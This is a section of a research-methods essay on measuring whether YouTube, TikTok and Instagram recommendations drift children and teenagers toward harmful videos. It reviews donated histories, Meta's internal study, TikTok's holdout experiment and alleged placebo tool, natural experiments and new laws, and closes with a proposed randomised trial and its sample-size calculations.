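Donated histories depend on data-protection law, which lets people in Britain and the European Union demand a copy of the data a platform holds about them. They can then pass it to researchers. What the copies contain varies by platform. *What the Tech Giants don’t want you to know* (2025), a study by Analysis & Numbers for the Danish government, used data donated by 219 people. YouTube's files went back to the creation of each account and TikTok's covered about a year of viewing, but Instagram's contained no list of the videos people had seen.

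A YouTube history leaves out the suggestions a child ignored, so it can't show how many harmful videos YouTube recommended to her. TikTok's history is more useful because each video plays as soon as it appears, so the history includes videos the child skipped. In Revealing Reality's *Infinite Scroll*, a British study of 23 teenagers aged 14 to 16, one 16-year-old's history for January 2026 contained 31,656 videos. The teenager had watched 19,519 of them for five seconds or less. A researcher could compare the share of harmful videos among everything TikTok played with the share among those the teenager kept watching.

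### What young children watch

In spring 2020 Jenny Radesky and her colleagues analysed more than 1,600 videos that children aged 8 and under from 183 families had watched on the main YouTube site. Mostafavi reports in *Young Kids’ YouTube Viewing Dominated by Consumerism, Ads* that one in four videos was meant for older audiences and 27% were not age-appropriate. Three in ten contained at least mild physical violence, and about 6% had mild or moderate sexual content. These figures are far higher than those from the simulated toddler walks, partly because the coders counted mild violence and games such as Fortnite.

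Exposure to such material did not differ by the child's age. If children drifted steadily toward it for years, eight-year-olds should have seen more of it than toddlers. The finding is only weak evidence against steady drift, because the study compared different children at each age and 183 families are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

The lists were also short. Common Sense Media's *YouTube videos devoid of diversity* describes a related analysis in which parents or children listed the last videos watched, for a total of 1,242 videos from 254 children and teenagers. That is about five each, which could all come from one afternoon. For *YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers*, researchers helped families collect each child's last ten YouTube links. If 2% of the videos toddlers watched were harmful, and each video's chance of being harmful didn't depend on the others, about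 four in five lists of ten would contain no harmful videos. Researchers can use lists like these to estimate exposure across many children, but not to show how one child's viewing changes.

### Teenagers' donated histories

Much longer records exist. *Interactive visualizations for adolescents to understand and challenge algorithmic profiling* (2026) describes 27 adolescents aged 12 to 16 who uploaded their viewing histories from YouTube, Netflix and TikTok. The histories ranged from 100 to 60,000 videos and went back up to five years. The researchers tested a tool that shows teenagers their own viewing. They did not measure harm, but a study of drift could use the same kind of file.

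The Danish researchers checked 1,000 randomly chosen videos from each platform and judged 1.8% of those from YouTube and 2% of those from TikTok harmful. They counted only explicit harm, so they usually left out a video of an extreme workout routine. Most of their donors were adults, with a median age of 20. The TikTok donors saw an average of 381 videos a day, so a 2% share would mean seven or eight harmful ones daily. The donors' time on YouTube rose from 36 to 70 minutes a day after Shorts appeared. If the share of harmful videos stayed the same, they would have spent about twice as long on harmful videos without any drift toward them.

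Analysis & Numbers also followed one TikTok session of a 16-year-old boy, who went through 82 videos in about 20 minutes. After three minutes of dancing, news and advertisements, he came across a clip recorded during a school shooting and watched it to the end. Later he watched security footage of a fight twice, and scrolled past footage of a gang shooting. The session ended with a baby and a cat, then a music video. The violent clips were scattered through the session and did not build up towards the end. But the researchers chose this session as an illustration, and they couldn't tell from the file why TikTok had selected any of the clips.

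The seven British teenagers who donated their TikTok histories saw an average of 708 videos a day. In a separate article, Revealing Reality reports that several 14- and 15-year-olds among them had sexualised videos in their feeds. Three of the teenagers saw advertisements for gambling or alcohol, and all three had accounts registered to someone over 18, so their feeds reflect what TikTok shows teenagers it treats as adults. The analysis covered only January 2026, so it is evidence of what the teenagers saw, not of whether their feeds drifted towards harmful videos over time.

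Asking teenagers what they have seen is easier than collecting their watch histories, but their answers depend on what the survey asks. Most of the Chinese adolescents whom Zhou and colleagues surveyed said they had come across harmful material, yet many reported little discomfort. A survey that asked only about upsetting videos would have missed much of the harmful material they saw.

### Meta's study of body image

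Platforms can link what users see to how they feel, and Meta did so in an internal study of Instagram that became public in October 2025. Reuters' *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens* describes the study. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers whether they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then reviewed by hand a sample of what those teenagers saw over three months.

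| Share of what teenagers saw | Often felt bad about their bodies (223) | Other teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Posts close to eating-disorder material | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| Provocative material more broadly, such as risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering | 27% | 13.6% |

The posts in the first row displayed or judged bodies, or dealt with disordered eating. They did not break Instagram's rules, and Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive material the researchers found. A study that relied on the platform's own labels would have overlooked almost all of it.

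The gap has at least three possible explanations. The posts may have made teenagers feel worse. Teenagers who already felt bad may have lingered on such posts, which led the recommender to show them more. Or something else, such as a sport or a group of friends preoccupied with weight, may have affected both how they felt and which posts they saw. Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish the causal direction.

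A moderate difference in behaviour would be enough for the second explanation to work. By the earlier formula for a viewer's choices, if 3.3% of posts are of this kind and a teenager is 3.4 times as likely to dwell on one of them as on any other post, these posts will make up 10.5% of what the teenager dwells on. A feed that copied that mix would reproduce Meta's gap even if the posts had no effect on anyone's mood.

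Radesky reviewed the document for Reuters and said it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. She pointed out that much of what people see comes from the feed, not search. That makes deliberate searching a less likely explanation, but a feed also responds to how long users linger on posts. Her reading is compatible with the researchers' caution, because Instagram may have shown vulnerable teenagers more of these posts based on their behavior, whether or not the posts made them feel worse.

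Repeated measurements would help to show which came first. Yap, Skeggs and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents*, tested whether a suitable method works, though not whether feeds cause harm. For two weeks, an app asked British teenagers aged 13 to 18 about their mood, body satisfaction and social life three times a day. The teenagers then donated their Instagram or TikTok data. On average, they answered 74% of the prompts. In a full study, researchers could check whether a teenager's mood fell before or after the feed changed, although a third factor could still have caused both.

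### What the adult panels add

The best records of how people reach harmful channels come from adults watching political videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used desktop browsing records from their American panel to find the page each person visited just before each video.

| Page visited just before | Left-leaning videos | Centrist videos | Far-right videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 40% | 32% | 36% |
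| YouTube homepage | 11% | 9% | 8% |
| Search | 10% | 14% | 6% |
| A channel's page | 3% | 2% | 7% |
| Another website | 34% | 40% | 41% |
| Other | 2% | 3% | 2% |

They concluded that people were about twice as likely to reach a far-right video from somewhere other than a previous video. But they counted the homepage among those other sources, and YouTube's recommender also chooses the videos shown there. Including the homepage raises the share that recommendations could explain from 36% to 44%. The share could be higher still, because some videos that seemed to follow a visit to another website may have started in a background tab.

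By the same count, recommendations could explain 51% of views of left-leaning videos and 41% of views of centrist ones. Compared with these, far-right videos did not depend unusually heavily on the recommender.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues used the same panel to follow people over time, grouping viewers each month by the kind of political channel that dominated their viewing. Most stayed in the same group. About 1% of the centrist group moved to the far-right group the next month, compared with 4% of the right-wing group. A person needed only one minute of political viewing in a month to be included, so a single video could put a light viewer in a new group. A study of children should require more viewing than that before counting a child as having moved.

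Unlike the panel, Chen and colleagues' browser plug-in saved the suggestions shown beside each video, 18 on average. It therefore recorded the videos people didn't choose as well as the ones they did.

| Channel being watched | Suggestions shown that led to alternative or extremist channels | Suggestions followed that led there |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative | 50.3% | 53.7% |
| Extremist | 54.3% | 73.8% |

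YouTube regularly offered such suggestions to viewers of both alternative and extremist channels. Viewers of alternative channels followed them roughly in proportion to how often they appeared, while viewers of extremist channels were about 2.4 times as likely to choose a given suggestion of this kind as any other.

Many participants in the plug-in study had answered questions about women in a 2018 survey, before their viewing was recorded. The study's statistical model predicted that in 2020, people with the least hostile answers would watch alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week and those with the most hostile answers for 383 minutes. This points to self-selection, but Chen and colleagues caution that YouTube's recommendations could have shaped some people's attitudes before 2018. About half of the views of alternative and extremist channels came from outside YouTube, compared with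 about 41% for ordinary channels.

A survey of children's tastes at the start of a study would be most useful if the children had only just begun to use the platform, because its recommendations would have had little chance to shape their answers.

### An analysis that could detect drift

The study should begin with children who watch only safe creators. Selecting children this way can by itself produce an apparent rise in harmful viewing, as can selecting sessions that start from a safe video. The researchers should therefore select the children based on one month of viewing and measure their starting level in the next.

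They can then compare each child with his or her own earlier viewing, which removes stable differences between families. Age needs a separate adjustment. Let h be the harmful share of a child's viewing, labelled by one fixed standard, and let A be the average share among all children of a given age, measured on a single date. The adjusted change is

D = [h(late) − h(early)] − [A(older age) − A(younger age)]

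Suppose a girl's harmful share rises from 1% at age eight to 4% at age nine, while the average rises from 2% to 3% between those ages. Her share rose three points, and subtracting one point for ordinary growing up gives a D of two. This adjustment may remove too much, because if recommendations have already caused nine-year-olds in general to drift, the average includes that drift and the formula subtracts it too.

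Next, the researchers record how the child reached each new creator. A YouTube history partly shows this because it includes searches. If a child searches for a creator's name and opens one of the creator's videos ten seconds later, the route is clear. But the history can't reliably show whether the child came from the homepage, a suggestion beside a video, or a link in a friend's message. A plug-in or screen recording can show this, but it requires more from the family.

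The last step is to put the events in order. If a child watches recommended videos from a harmful creator and only later searches for similar videos or subscribes, the recommender may have introduced the interest. If the searches or subscriptions come first, the recommender was probably responding to an existing interest. These records don't show what children hear from friends or on the playground, so even a recommendation with no related activity before it may follow an interest that began elsewhere.

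### A worked example of arrivals by route

Suppose researchers follow 200 children for six months. The children come across 4,080 creators who are new to them, and 80 of those creators are harmful.

| How the child reached the new creator | Safe creators | Harmful creators | Harmful share of arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion beside a video, or autoplay | 1,400 | 20 | 1.4% |
| Homepage or short-video feed | 1,000 | 28 | 2.7% |
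| Search | 1,000 | 16 | 1.6% |
| Familiar creator's page or playlist | 400 | 4 | 1.0% |
| Link from a friend or another app | 200 | 12 | 5.7% |
| All routes | 4,000 | 80 | 2.0% |

Recommendations led to 60% of the harmful creators the children found (48 of 80) and 60% of the safe ones (2,400 of 4,000), so the recommender was not favouring harm. Reporting only the first figure would be accurate but misleading, because recommendations were the main way these children found new creators of any kind. Creators reached through friends' links were the most likely to be harmful, though those links led to only 12 of the 80 harmful creators.

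The researchers then look back over the month before each of the 48 recommended arrivals. In 18 cases, the child had already searched for something similar, subscribed to a related channel or opened a related link. The other 30 (62.5%) showed no sign of earlier interest, so they are the arrivals the recommender is most likely to have caused. The same check on safe creators might find no earlier interest in 1,500 of 2,400 cases, also 62.5%, in which case harmful creators would again be no different from the rest.

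To show drift, we also need to know when these arrivals happened during the six months. Suppose 12 of the 48 recommended harmful arrivals came in the first three months and 36 in the last three, while the number of safe arrivals stayed level. If most of the increase came before any rise in the children's own searches, the recommender could well be the cause. If searches rose first, self-selection would be the more likely cause.

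### Consent, shared accounts and who volunteers

The people whose viewing matters most may be missing from the data. At each stage of recruitment, some families drop out.

| Study | People approached or signed up | Gave viewing data |
|---|---|---|
| *YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers* | 200 regular viewers | 158 (79%) |
| Revealing Reality, TikTok histories | 23 teenagers | 7 (30%) |
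| Chen and colleagues | 4,000 adults surveyed | 1,181 (30%) |
| Yap and colleagues, Instagram data | 558 teenagers signed up | 150 (27%) |
| Yap and colleagues, TikTok data | 558 teenagers signed up | 125 (22%) |

Yap and colleagues report much higher donation rates, 78.9% for Instagram and 65.8% for TikTok, but those appear to be percentages of only the 190 teenagers who completed the final questionnaire. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) reports a larger drop in participation. Of 1,590 TikTok users invited to donate their histories, 430 signed up, and 203 of those never came back, most likely because of privacy worries.

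Volunteers can differ from everyone else in ways that affect the result. In the plug-in study, 33% of the full survey sample had voted for Donald Trump in 2016, compared with 19% of those who installed the plug-in, even after weighting. For children, the bias could go either way. Worried parents may be more eager to take part, while parents who pay little attention to their children's viewing may never answer the invitation. If the 27% who donate drift at a rate of 3%, and the rest drift at twice that rate, the rate for the whole group is 5.2%.

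A small study can also miss rare cases. In the plug-in study, 0.6% of the adults accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. If harmful viewing among children were as concentrated, a study of 190 children would have about a one in three chance of including none of the heaviest viewers.

Privacy safeguards also affect what researchers can find. In the British trial, participants under 16 needed a parent's consent, and only 58 of the 355 participants with a recorded age were that young. The software extracted the relevant data on the teenager's own device, and teenagers could delete anything they did not want to share. This protection is reasonable, but teenagers may delete the records of harmful videos, so researchers should at least record how much each person removes. Researchers also need to explain the process clearly, since some teenagers in the discussion groups thought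 that donating data meant handing over their passwords.

Recording what children watch can change their behaviour. Revealing Reality found that children skip videos with adult themes especially quickly when they know a researcher will watch the recording. A viewing history that the platform compiled before the child heard of the study avoids this problem.

Toddlers rarely have accounts of their own. The toddler study had no data for 42 regular viewers. Some had watched without an account or with the history switched off, and some had used a device the parent did not have to hand. When a child used a parent's account, the researchers left out the parent's viewing. Cartoons that an older sister watched on the same account would be harder to remove. The YouTube Kids app offered no viewing history until February 2025, so the study could not collect links from children who used only that app.

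Adults could donate their YouTube viewing records from childhood. Most of the Danish donors were under 15 when their records began, and 5% were under 9. An 18-year-old can consent without a parent and hand over nine years of viewing. Researchers would have to account for harmful videos that YouTube has since deleted, and donors may not remember which videos a younger brother chose.

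## Experiments that change the recommendations

Records of real children's viewing can show that harmful viewing rose, but not how much of the rise a different recommender would have prevented. Researchers can measure this with an experiment in which they randomly assign viewers either to get changed recommendations or to keep the existing ones.

Chance matters because families who choose a setting differ from families who don't. Suppose, as an invented case, that half of all families are watchful. With autoplay off, 6% of children in watchful families and 12% of children in other families would reach a harmful creator within a month. Autoplay adds two percentage points in both kinds of family. If every watchful family turns autoplay off and every other family leaves it on, a survey will find 14% with autoplay and 6% without:

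observed gap (8) = effect of autoplay (2) + difference between the families (6)

If researchers instead assign each family to a group by coin toss, about half the families in each group will be watchful. The shares will be about 11% and 9%, and the two-point gap will be the true effect.

Some children will still choose to search for horror, but about as many will do so in each group, so self-selection can't explain a difference between the groups. Random assignment also balances traits that nobody has measured. Shalizi and Thomas showed that observational records cannot do this in general. Small groups can still differ by chance, and confidence intervals account for that.

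### Balanced and slanted suggestions

In *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) ran three experiments of this kind with 7,851 American adults. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about a political issue. For each video, they took YouTube's own suggestions and kept those that argued for one side of the same issue.

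| Issue | Where participants came from | People |
|---|---|---|
| Gun control | MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks | 2,583 |
| Minimum wage | MTurk | 2,442 |
| Minimum wage | YouGov, a polling company | 2,826 |

Each person began with an assigned video, then chose each next one from four suggestions, up to five videos in total. In the balanced version, two suggestions took the same side as the video just watched and two took the opposite side. In the slanted version, three took the same side and one took the opposite side. Liberals always began with a liberal video and conservatives with a conservative one. For people with moderate views, the starting video was also chosen at random.

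Someone clicking at random in the slanted version would have a 75% chance of first picking a video from the side they started on. That chance falls to 62.5%, 56% and 53% over the next three choices, because the suggestions follow whichever side the person picked last. The average is 62%, 12 points above the 50% expected in the balanced version. In the experiments, the slanted version moved conservatives' choices 13 points towards their own side, about as much as random clicking would, and moved liberals' choices 5 points towards theirs.

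The starting video mattered only when the suggestions reinforced it. In the slanted version, moderates who began with a conservative video then chose far fewer liberal videos than moderates who began with a liberal one. This difference disappeared in the balanced version. If the same holds for harmful videos, what a child watches after opening a friend's link to one will depend heavily on the suggestions beside it.

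Slanted recommendations increased viewing time by 7.3 minutes for one group of moderates and reduced it by 4.9 minutes for another. The average session lasted 18 minutes.

The effects on opinions were much weaker. The researchers surveyed people about a week before the session and right after it, and placed their views on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The slanted version made only two detectable differences, both in the YouGov study. Conservatives moved by 0.03, and moderates who began with a conservative video moved by 0.05.

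Changing the suggestions in this study did change what people watched, and the fear about children is mainly about what they watch, so the study doesn't prove that recommendations do little. The weak effects on opinion are also hard to generalize to children. The participants were adults, many with settled views, who watched five videos about gun control or wages, whereas a child may use a recommender every day for years. The site also didn't learn from anyone's history, so it couldn't reproduce the feedback that might slowly make a feed worse. Liu and colleagues say that they can't rule out effects from long exposure or effects on small, susceptible groups, which are the effects that worry parents most.

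### TikTok's holdout group

Platforms can run much longer experiments on their real feeds. In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to stop feeds from filling with videos on one potentially harmful theme, such as loneliness or extreme dieting. It kept the old version for a holdout group of 10% of its American users, about 15 million people. A holdout group is a random set of users who don't get a change, so that the platform can measure the change's effect.

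The details come from a 14-page TikTok document from March 2023, which is under court seal. Bloomberg Businessweek described it in August 2026. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the test ran for up to a year and that TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed would reduce "stickiness". In business, that word refers to how reliably users come back, not to whether one harmful video follows another. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026) quotes TikTok as saying it had struck "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily users and other core metrics.

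The document is TikTok's review of one account in the holdout group. The account belonged to a 16-year-old boy from New York. The company's software randomly selected him on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide the next month. The reviewers examined the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. They found that 73% dealt with themes such as sadness or personal struggles without breaking TikTok's rules, and that almost 10% broke the rules. They wrote that the protections "did not take effect on this user by design".

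This is strong evidence of what the boy saw and of TikTok's decision to leave the feature off. It doesn't show what his feed would have contained with the feature on, or whether he would have lived. A single account has no comparison group, although the experiment as a whole had a very large one.

Two US senators, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, asked for that comparison in a letter of 19 August, published on the U.S. Senate (2026) website. Their 13 questions included how successful the feature had been in the test at reducing repeated exposure to potentially harmful videos. They also asked how many minors were in each group and whether TikTok had assessed the risks beforehand. They gave TikTok until 1 September to answer.

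New York's attorney general, who is suing TikTok, has since added the test to her complaint and alleges a second kind of experiment. According to *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026), she claims that in 2023 TikTok gave thousands of users, including teenagers and children, a version of its Algo Refresh tool that did nothing when they tried to reset their recommendations. TikTok allegedly compared how long these users and those with the working version stayed on the app, and what happened to advertising revenue.

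*TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports TikTok's reply. The company confirmed in a court filing that its tests may leave some users with the original version of the app, but denied that this makes the app less safe for them. It also said that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to learn how they work in practice.

### The objection to withholding protection

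The people in the holdout group had lost nothing compared with their own feeds a year earlier, which is the baseline TikTok uses. New York instead compares them with the other 90% of users, whose feeds had a protection that TikTok had already built and that the holdout group did not have.

Withholding something that might help can be acceptable. Medical researchers do it when they have "equipoise", which means real uncertainty about which treatment is better. TikTok could argue that nobody knew whether its new feature worked, and that a feature that breaks up a run of videos on one theme might replace them with something worse. The senators accept that companies commonly test whether features are effective. They object that TikTok seemed intent on learning how much engagement it would lose by making the product safer. Uncertainty about revenue does not justify withholding a protection from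 a child.

Consent is a separate problem. Patients in a medical trial know they are in one, and parents decide whether young children take part. TikTok announced in December 2021 that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos, but according to the U.S. Senate letter, it did not disclose that it was withholding this protection from a tenth of its American users.

The holdout was also far larger than most safety questions require. With 15 million people in it and 135 million outside it, TikTok could have detected a difference between rates of 1% and 0.992%. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.8% takes only about 35,000 people in each group. Very rare outcomes need bigger groups, but this is a reason to watch the results closely and stop early rather than run the test for a year.

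The alleged placebo test is harder to defend, because these users had asked for help and believed they had received it. According to the complaint, a TikTok product manager raised the same objection in an internal chat, writing that the feature was about transparency and control and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". A placebo does have a scientific use, because people may behave differently just because they pressed a button, and a dummy button separates that effect from the effect of a changed feed.

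### What a holdout could reveal about drift

The ethics of TikTok's test on teenagers are doubtful, but the test has already happened, and researchers could use its records to answer questions that they cannot answer with test accounts or donated histories. TikTok would know which videos it offered each teenager, which ones they watched and when the test began. Researchers could select the teenagers whose feeds were almost free of harmful videos in the month before the test, label a random sample of the videos each group saw after it began, and compare the two groups week by week.

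| Weeks since the test began | Harmful share, new feature | Harmful share, holdout | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 4 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0.5 points |
| 12 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 1.5 points |

A widening gap between the groups would show that the old algorithm caused drift and that the new feature prevented most of it. If both groups rose to 2.8%, the feature would have made no difference, and the cause of the rise could be the teenagers' changing tastes or some part of the recommender that both versions shared.

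An average could again hide a few badly affected teenagers, so the researchers should also count how many in each group had feeds that were, say, more than 20% harmful. The size of TikTok's test would help here. If one teenager in 10,000 had such a feed with the feature and two in 10,000 had one without it, researchers studying a few thousand people would find few or no cases. With a million teenagers in each group, they would find about 100 cases with the feature and 200 without it.

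The comparison would still measure one feature rather than the whole recommender. The groups also affect each other. Teenagers with the safer feed send links to friends in the holdout group, and a recommender that learns from everyone's viewing may improve the holdout group's recommendations too. Both effects would make the feature look less effective than it is.

### Protections that end at a birthday

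Some changes divide children into groups almost at random without anyone planning an experiment. YouTube turns autoplay off by default for users under 18, so a teenager a few weeks under 18 has a protection that an otherwise similar teenager a few weeks over 18 may lack. If harmful viewing jumps at 18, the lost protections are a likely cause.

Many teenagers give a false age, and some keep autoplay off after they turn 18. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the jump in the harmful share by the fall in the share of teenagers who have the protection:

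effect = jump in harmful share / fall in share protected

If the harmful share rises by 0.6 points at 18 and the share of teenagers with autoplay off falls by 60 points, the effect on those whose autoplay setting changed is 0.6 / 0.6, or one point. This calculation is right only if nothing else relevant changes on the same day. At 18 a YouTube user can also watch age-restricted videos and loses the limits on repetitive subjects, so the rise would reflect all three changes.

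Comparing teenagers on either side of a birthday is also better at detecting sudden changes than slow ones. Two teenagers born six weeks apart have different protections for only six weeks, until the younger one also becomes an adult, so drift that takes a year to develop would barely have begun.

### One state at a time

When a protection reaches some places before others, researchers can compare the change in one place with the change in another:

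effect = (change where the rule began) − (change elsewhere)

TikTok's settlement with Alabama allows an unusually clean test, because the company agreed to change how the app works for teenagers in that state. Suppose the harmful share of teenagers' feeds falls from 6% to 4% in Alabama and from 6.5% to 5.5% in Georgia over the same months. Subtracting Georgia's fall from Alabama's gives an estimated effect of one percentage point, half of what the Alabama figures alone would suggest. China's 2025 crackdown on harmful videos had no such comparison region.

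One state is a small sample, however many teenagers live there, because a local news story or a new school phone rule could also change what they watch. Researchers can check the result by calculating the same figure for every other state. If the settlement had no effect, Alabama would have a one in 50 chance of showing the largest fall.

The opportunity may not last. Meta's settlement covers nearly every state, so few American teenagers on Instagram remain outside it for comparison. The settlement also puts pressure on TikTok and Snap to make similar changes. Claims Journal reports that $5.3 billion of the payout, which could reach $18 billion, depends on the two companies committing to them. If TikTok makes the changes, teenagers in Georgia will soon have the same app as those in Alabama. Researchers need measurements from both states before that happens.

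### New laws

National laws affect more children, but they usually arrive everywhere in a country at once and change several things together.

| Place | Rule | Possible comparison | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Since 10 December 2025, major platforms must keep under-16s from having accounts | Children just under and just over 16 | Under-16s can still watch YouTube logged out |
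| United Kingdom | Since July 2025, platforms with risky recommenders must filter harmful material out of children's feeds | Children in similar countries | Platforms may change their feeds abroad too |
| European Union | The largest platforms must offer a feed that isn't based on profiling | Users with and without it | Users choose it for themselves |
| California | A 2024 law requires a parent's consent for personalised "addictive" feeds | Children in other states | Court challenges, and doubt about users' ages |
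| New York | A similar 2024 law takes effect 180 days after the state completes its rules | Children in other states | The law applies only once the rules are final |

Australia's law is the most dramatic of these experiments, but it tests the effect of losing an account, not of losing recommendations. A 14-year-old who watches YouTube logged out still gets suggestions beside each video, but she loses her subscriptions and any age-based protections, so her viewing could become safer or more harmful. New Zealand, which moved in August 2026 towards its own ban for under-16s, could serve as a comparison until that ban begins.

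The British rules show why a comparison country matters. After they began, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (since renamed the Center for Countering Digital Harm) found far fewer dangerous diet videos in its YouTube test. Tests in the United States and the European Union gave similar results, so the British result alone doesn't show that the law worked.

Congress has not settled on a rule. Carville reports that the House of Representatives passed a child safety bill in June 2026 without a "duty of care", a requirement that companies take reasonable steps to prevent harm to minors' mental health. In August, a Senate committee approved a rival bill that includes this duty. Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, judged the Senate bill unlikely to pass in the current session.

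### Access to the platforms' own results

Researchers could learn more from experiments that platforms have already run than from most new ones. Since 29 October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has let researchers vetted by a national regulator apply for the largest platforms' internal data. The law covers research into risks in the EU, so it could help researchers get data from tests on European children, but probably not from TikTok's American holdout.

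The same law makes these platforms assess the risks they create, including risks to minors. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), a report from Georgetown University, compared those assessments with internal documents released in American lawsuits. The documents showed that Meta and TikTok track in detail how particular features affect minors, but the companies' assessments contained little of this data. A request for "all data on harmful videos" would probably fail, so a better one would name a test and ask for the share of harmful videos offered to each group, by age and week, and the rule the company used to label videos as harmful.

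### A trial that adds protection

Researchers can also run an experiment without removing any child's existing protections. The trial below tests whether turning off personalisation keeps children aged 9 to 12 away from harmful creators on YouTube. Autoplay stays off for every child, since that is already the default for their age.

| Part of the trial | Choice |
|---|---|
| Families | Parent and child both agree; the child watched no harmful creator in the previous month |
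| Both groups | Autoplay off, an age-appropriate content setting, and a guide to the other controls |
| Personalisation-off group | Researchers help the parent clear the watch history and switch it off |
| Comparison group | Keeps the usual recommendations, with the offer of the same help after 12 weeks |
| Main outcome | Whether the child watches any harmful creator within 12 weeks |
| Measure of drift | Harmful share of viewing in weeks 9 to 12 minus the share in weeks 1 to 4 |

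Clearing a child's watch history and switching it off removes most of what YouTube uses to fill the homepage, but suggestions still appear beside each video. Researchers also lose their easiest source of data, so an app on each child's device has to record the videos watched in both groups. The people who label the creators shouldn't know which group a child is in.

This design still makes some families wait, but unlike in TikTok's test, every family knows about the trial, gains some protection on the first day and can change any setting without dropping out. The result is also uncertain. The bots that followed YouTube's recommendations often ended up with milder videos than real adults chose, and a child with an empty homepage may search more and find something worse.

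If a child in any group sees severe material, such as encouragement of self-harm, the researchers should alert the parent within a day. When the video comes from a harmful creator, the alert will not distort the main outcome, because the child has already been counted. But the alert could reduce later harmful viewing, so the researchers may underestimate drift.

An independent committee should look at the results once, when half of the children have finished, and stop the trial if the groups differ in either direction with a P-value below 0.005. This would take a difference of about 2.8 points. The committee should also be free to stop the trial for severe harms that are too rare to reach that threshold. The final analysis should use a P-value threshold of 0.048 instead of 0.05 to allow for the earlier look.

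### How many children?

Suppose 10% of the comparison group will reach a harmful creator in 12 weeks, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 8%. The earlier formula for test accounts works here too. For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the average of the two shares:

n = 15.7 × 0.09 × 0.91 / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

That gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. A common correction for the fact that children are counted in whole numbers raises the figure to about 3,300 per group. If 15% of families drop out, the researchers need to recruit about 3,900 per group.

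| Comparison group | Personalisation off | Children needed per group, before dropouts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| 10% | 9% | 13,500 |
| 2% | 1.6% | 17,300 |

If the effect is half as large, the trial needs roughly four times as many children. Labelling mistakes also increase the number needed. If the labellers recognise only 70% of harmful creators, a fall from 10% to 8% will look like a fall from 7% to 5.6%, and the trial will need about 4,700 children per group.

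The biggest threat to the trial is that families won't use the setting. According to KGI, Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional feature that reminded them to take a break. Suppose a trial only offered such a feature, and it cut the risk from 10% to 8% for the 1% who turned it on. The whole group's average risk would fall only to 9.98%, and detecting that drop would take about 35 million children per group. The researchers must therefore help each parent change the setting and check later that it is still off. They must also compare everyone originally assigned to each group, including families who switched back, because dropping those families would reintroduce self-selection.

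A trial with 3,200 children per group would be useful even if it found no difference. If 10% of each group reached a harmful creator, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of turning personalisation off would run from a decrease of about 1.5 percentage points to an increase of about 1.5. That would rule out a large benefit for children of this age over 12 weeks, but not a small benefit or one that takes years to appear.
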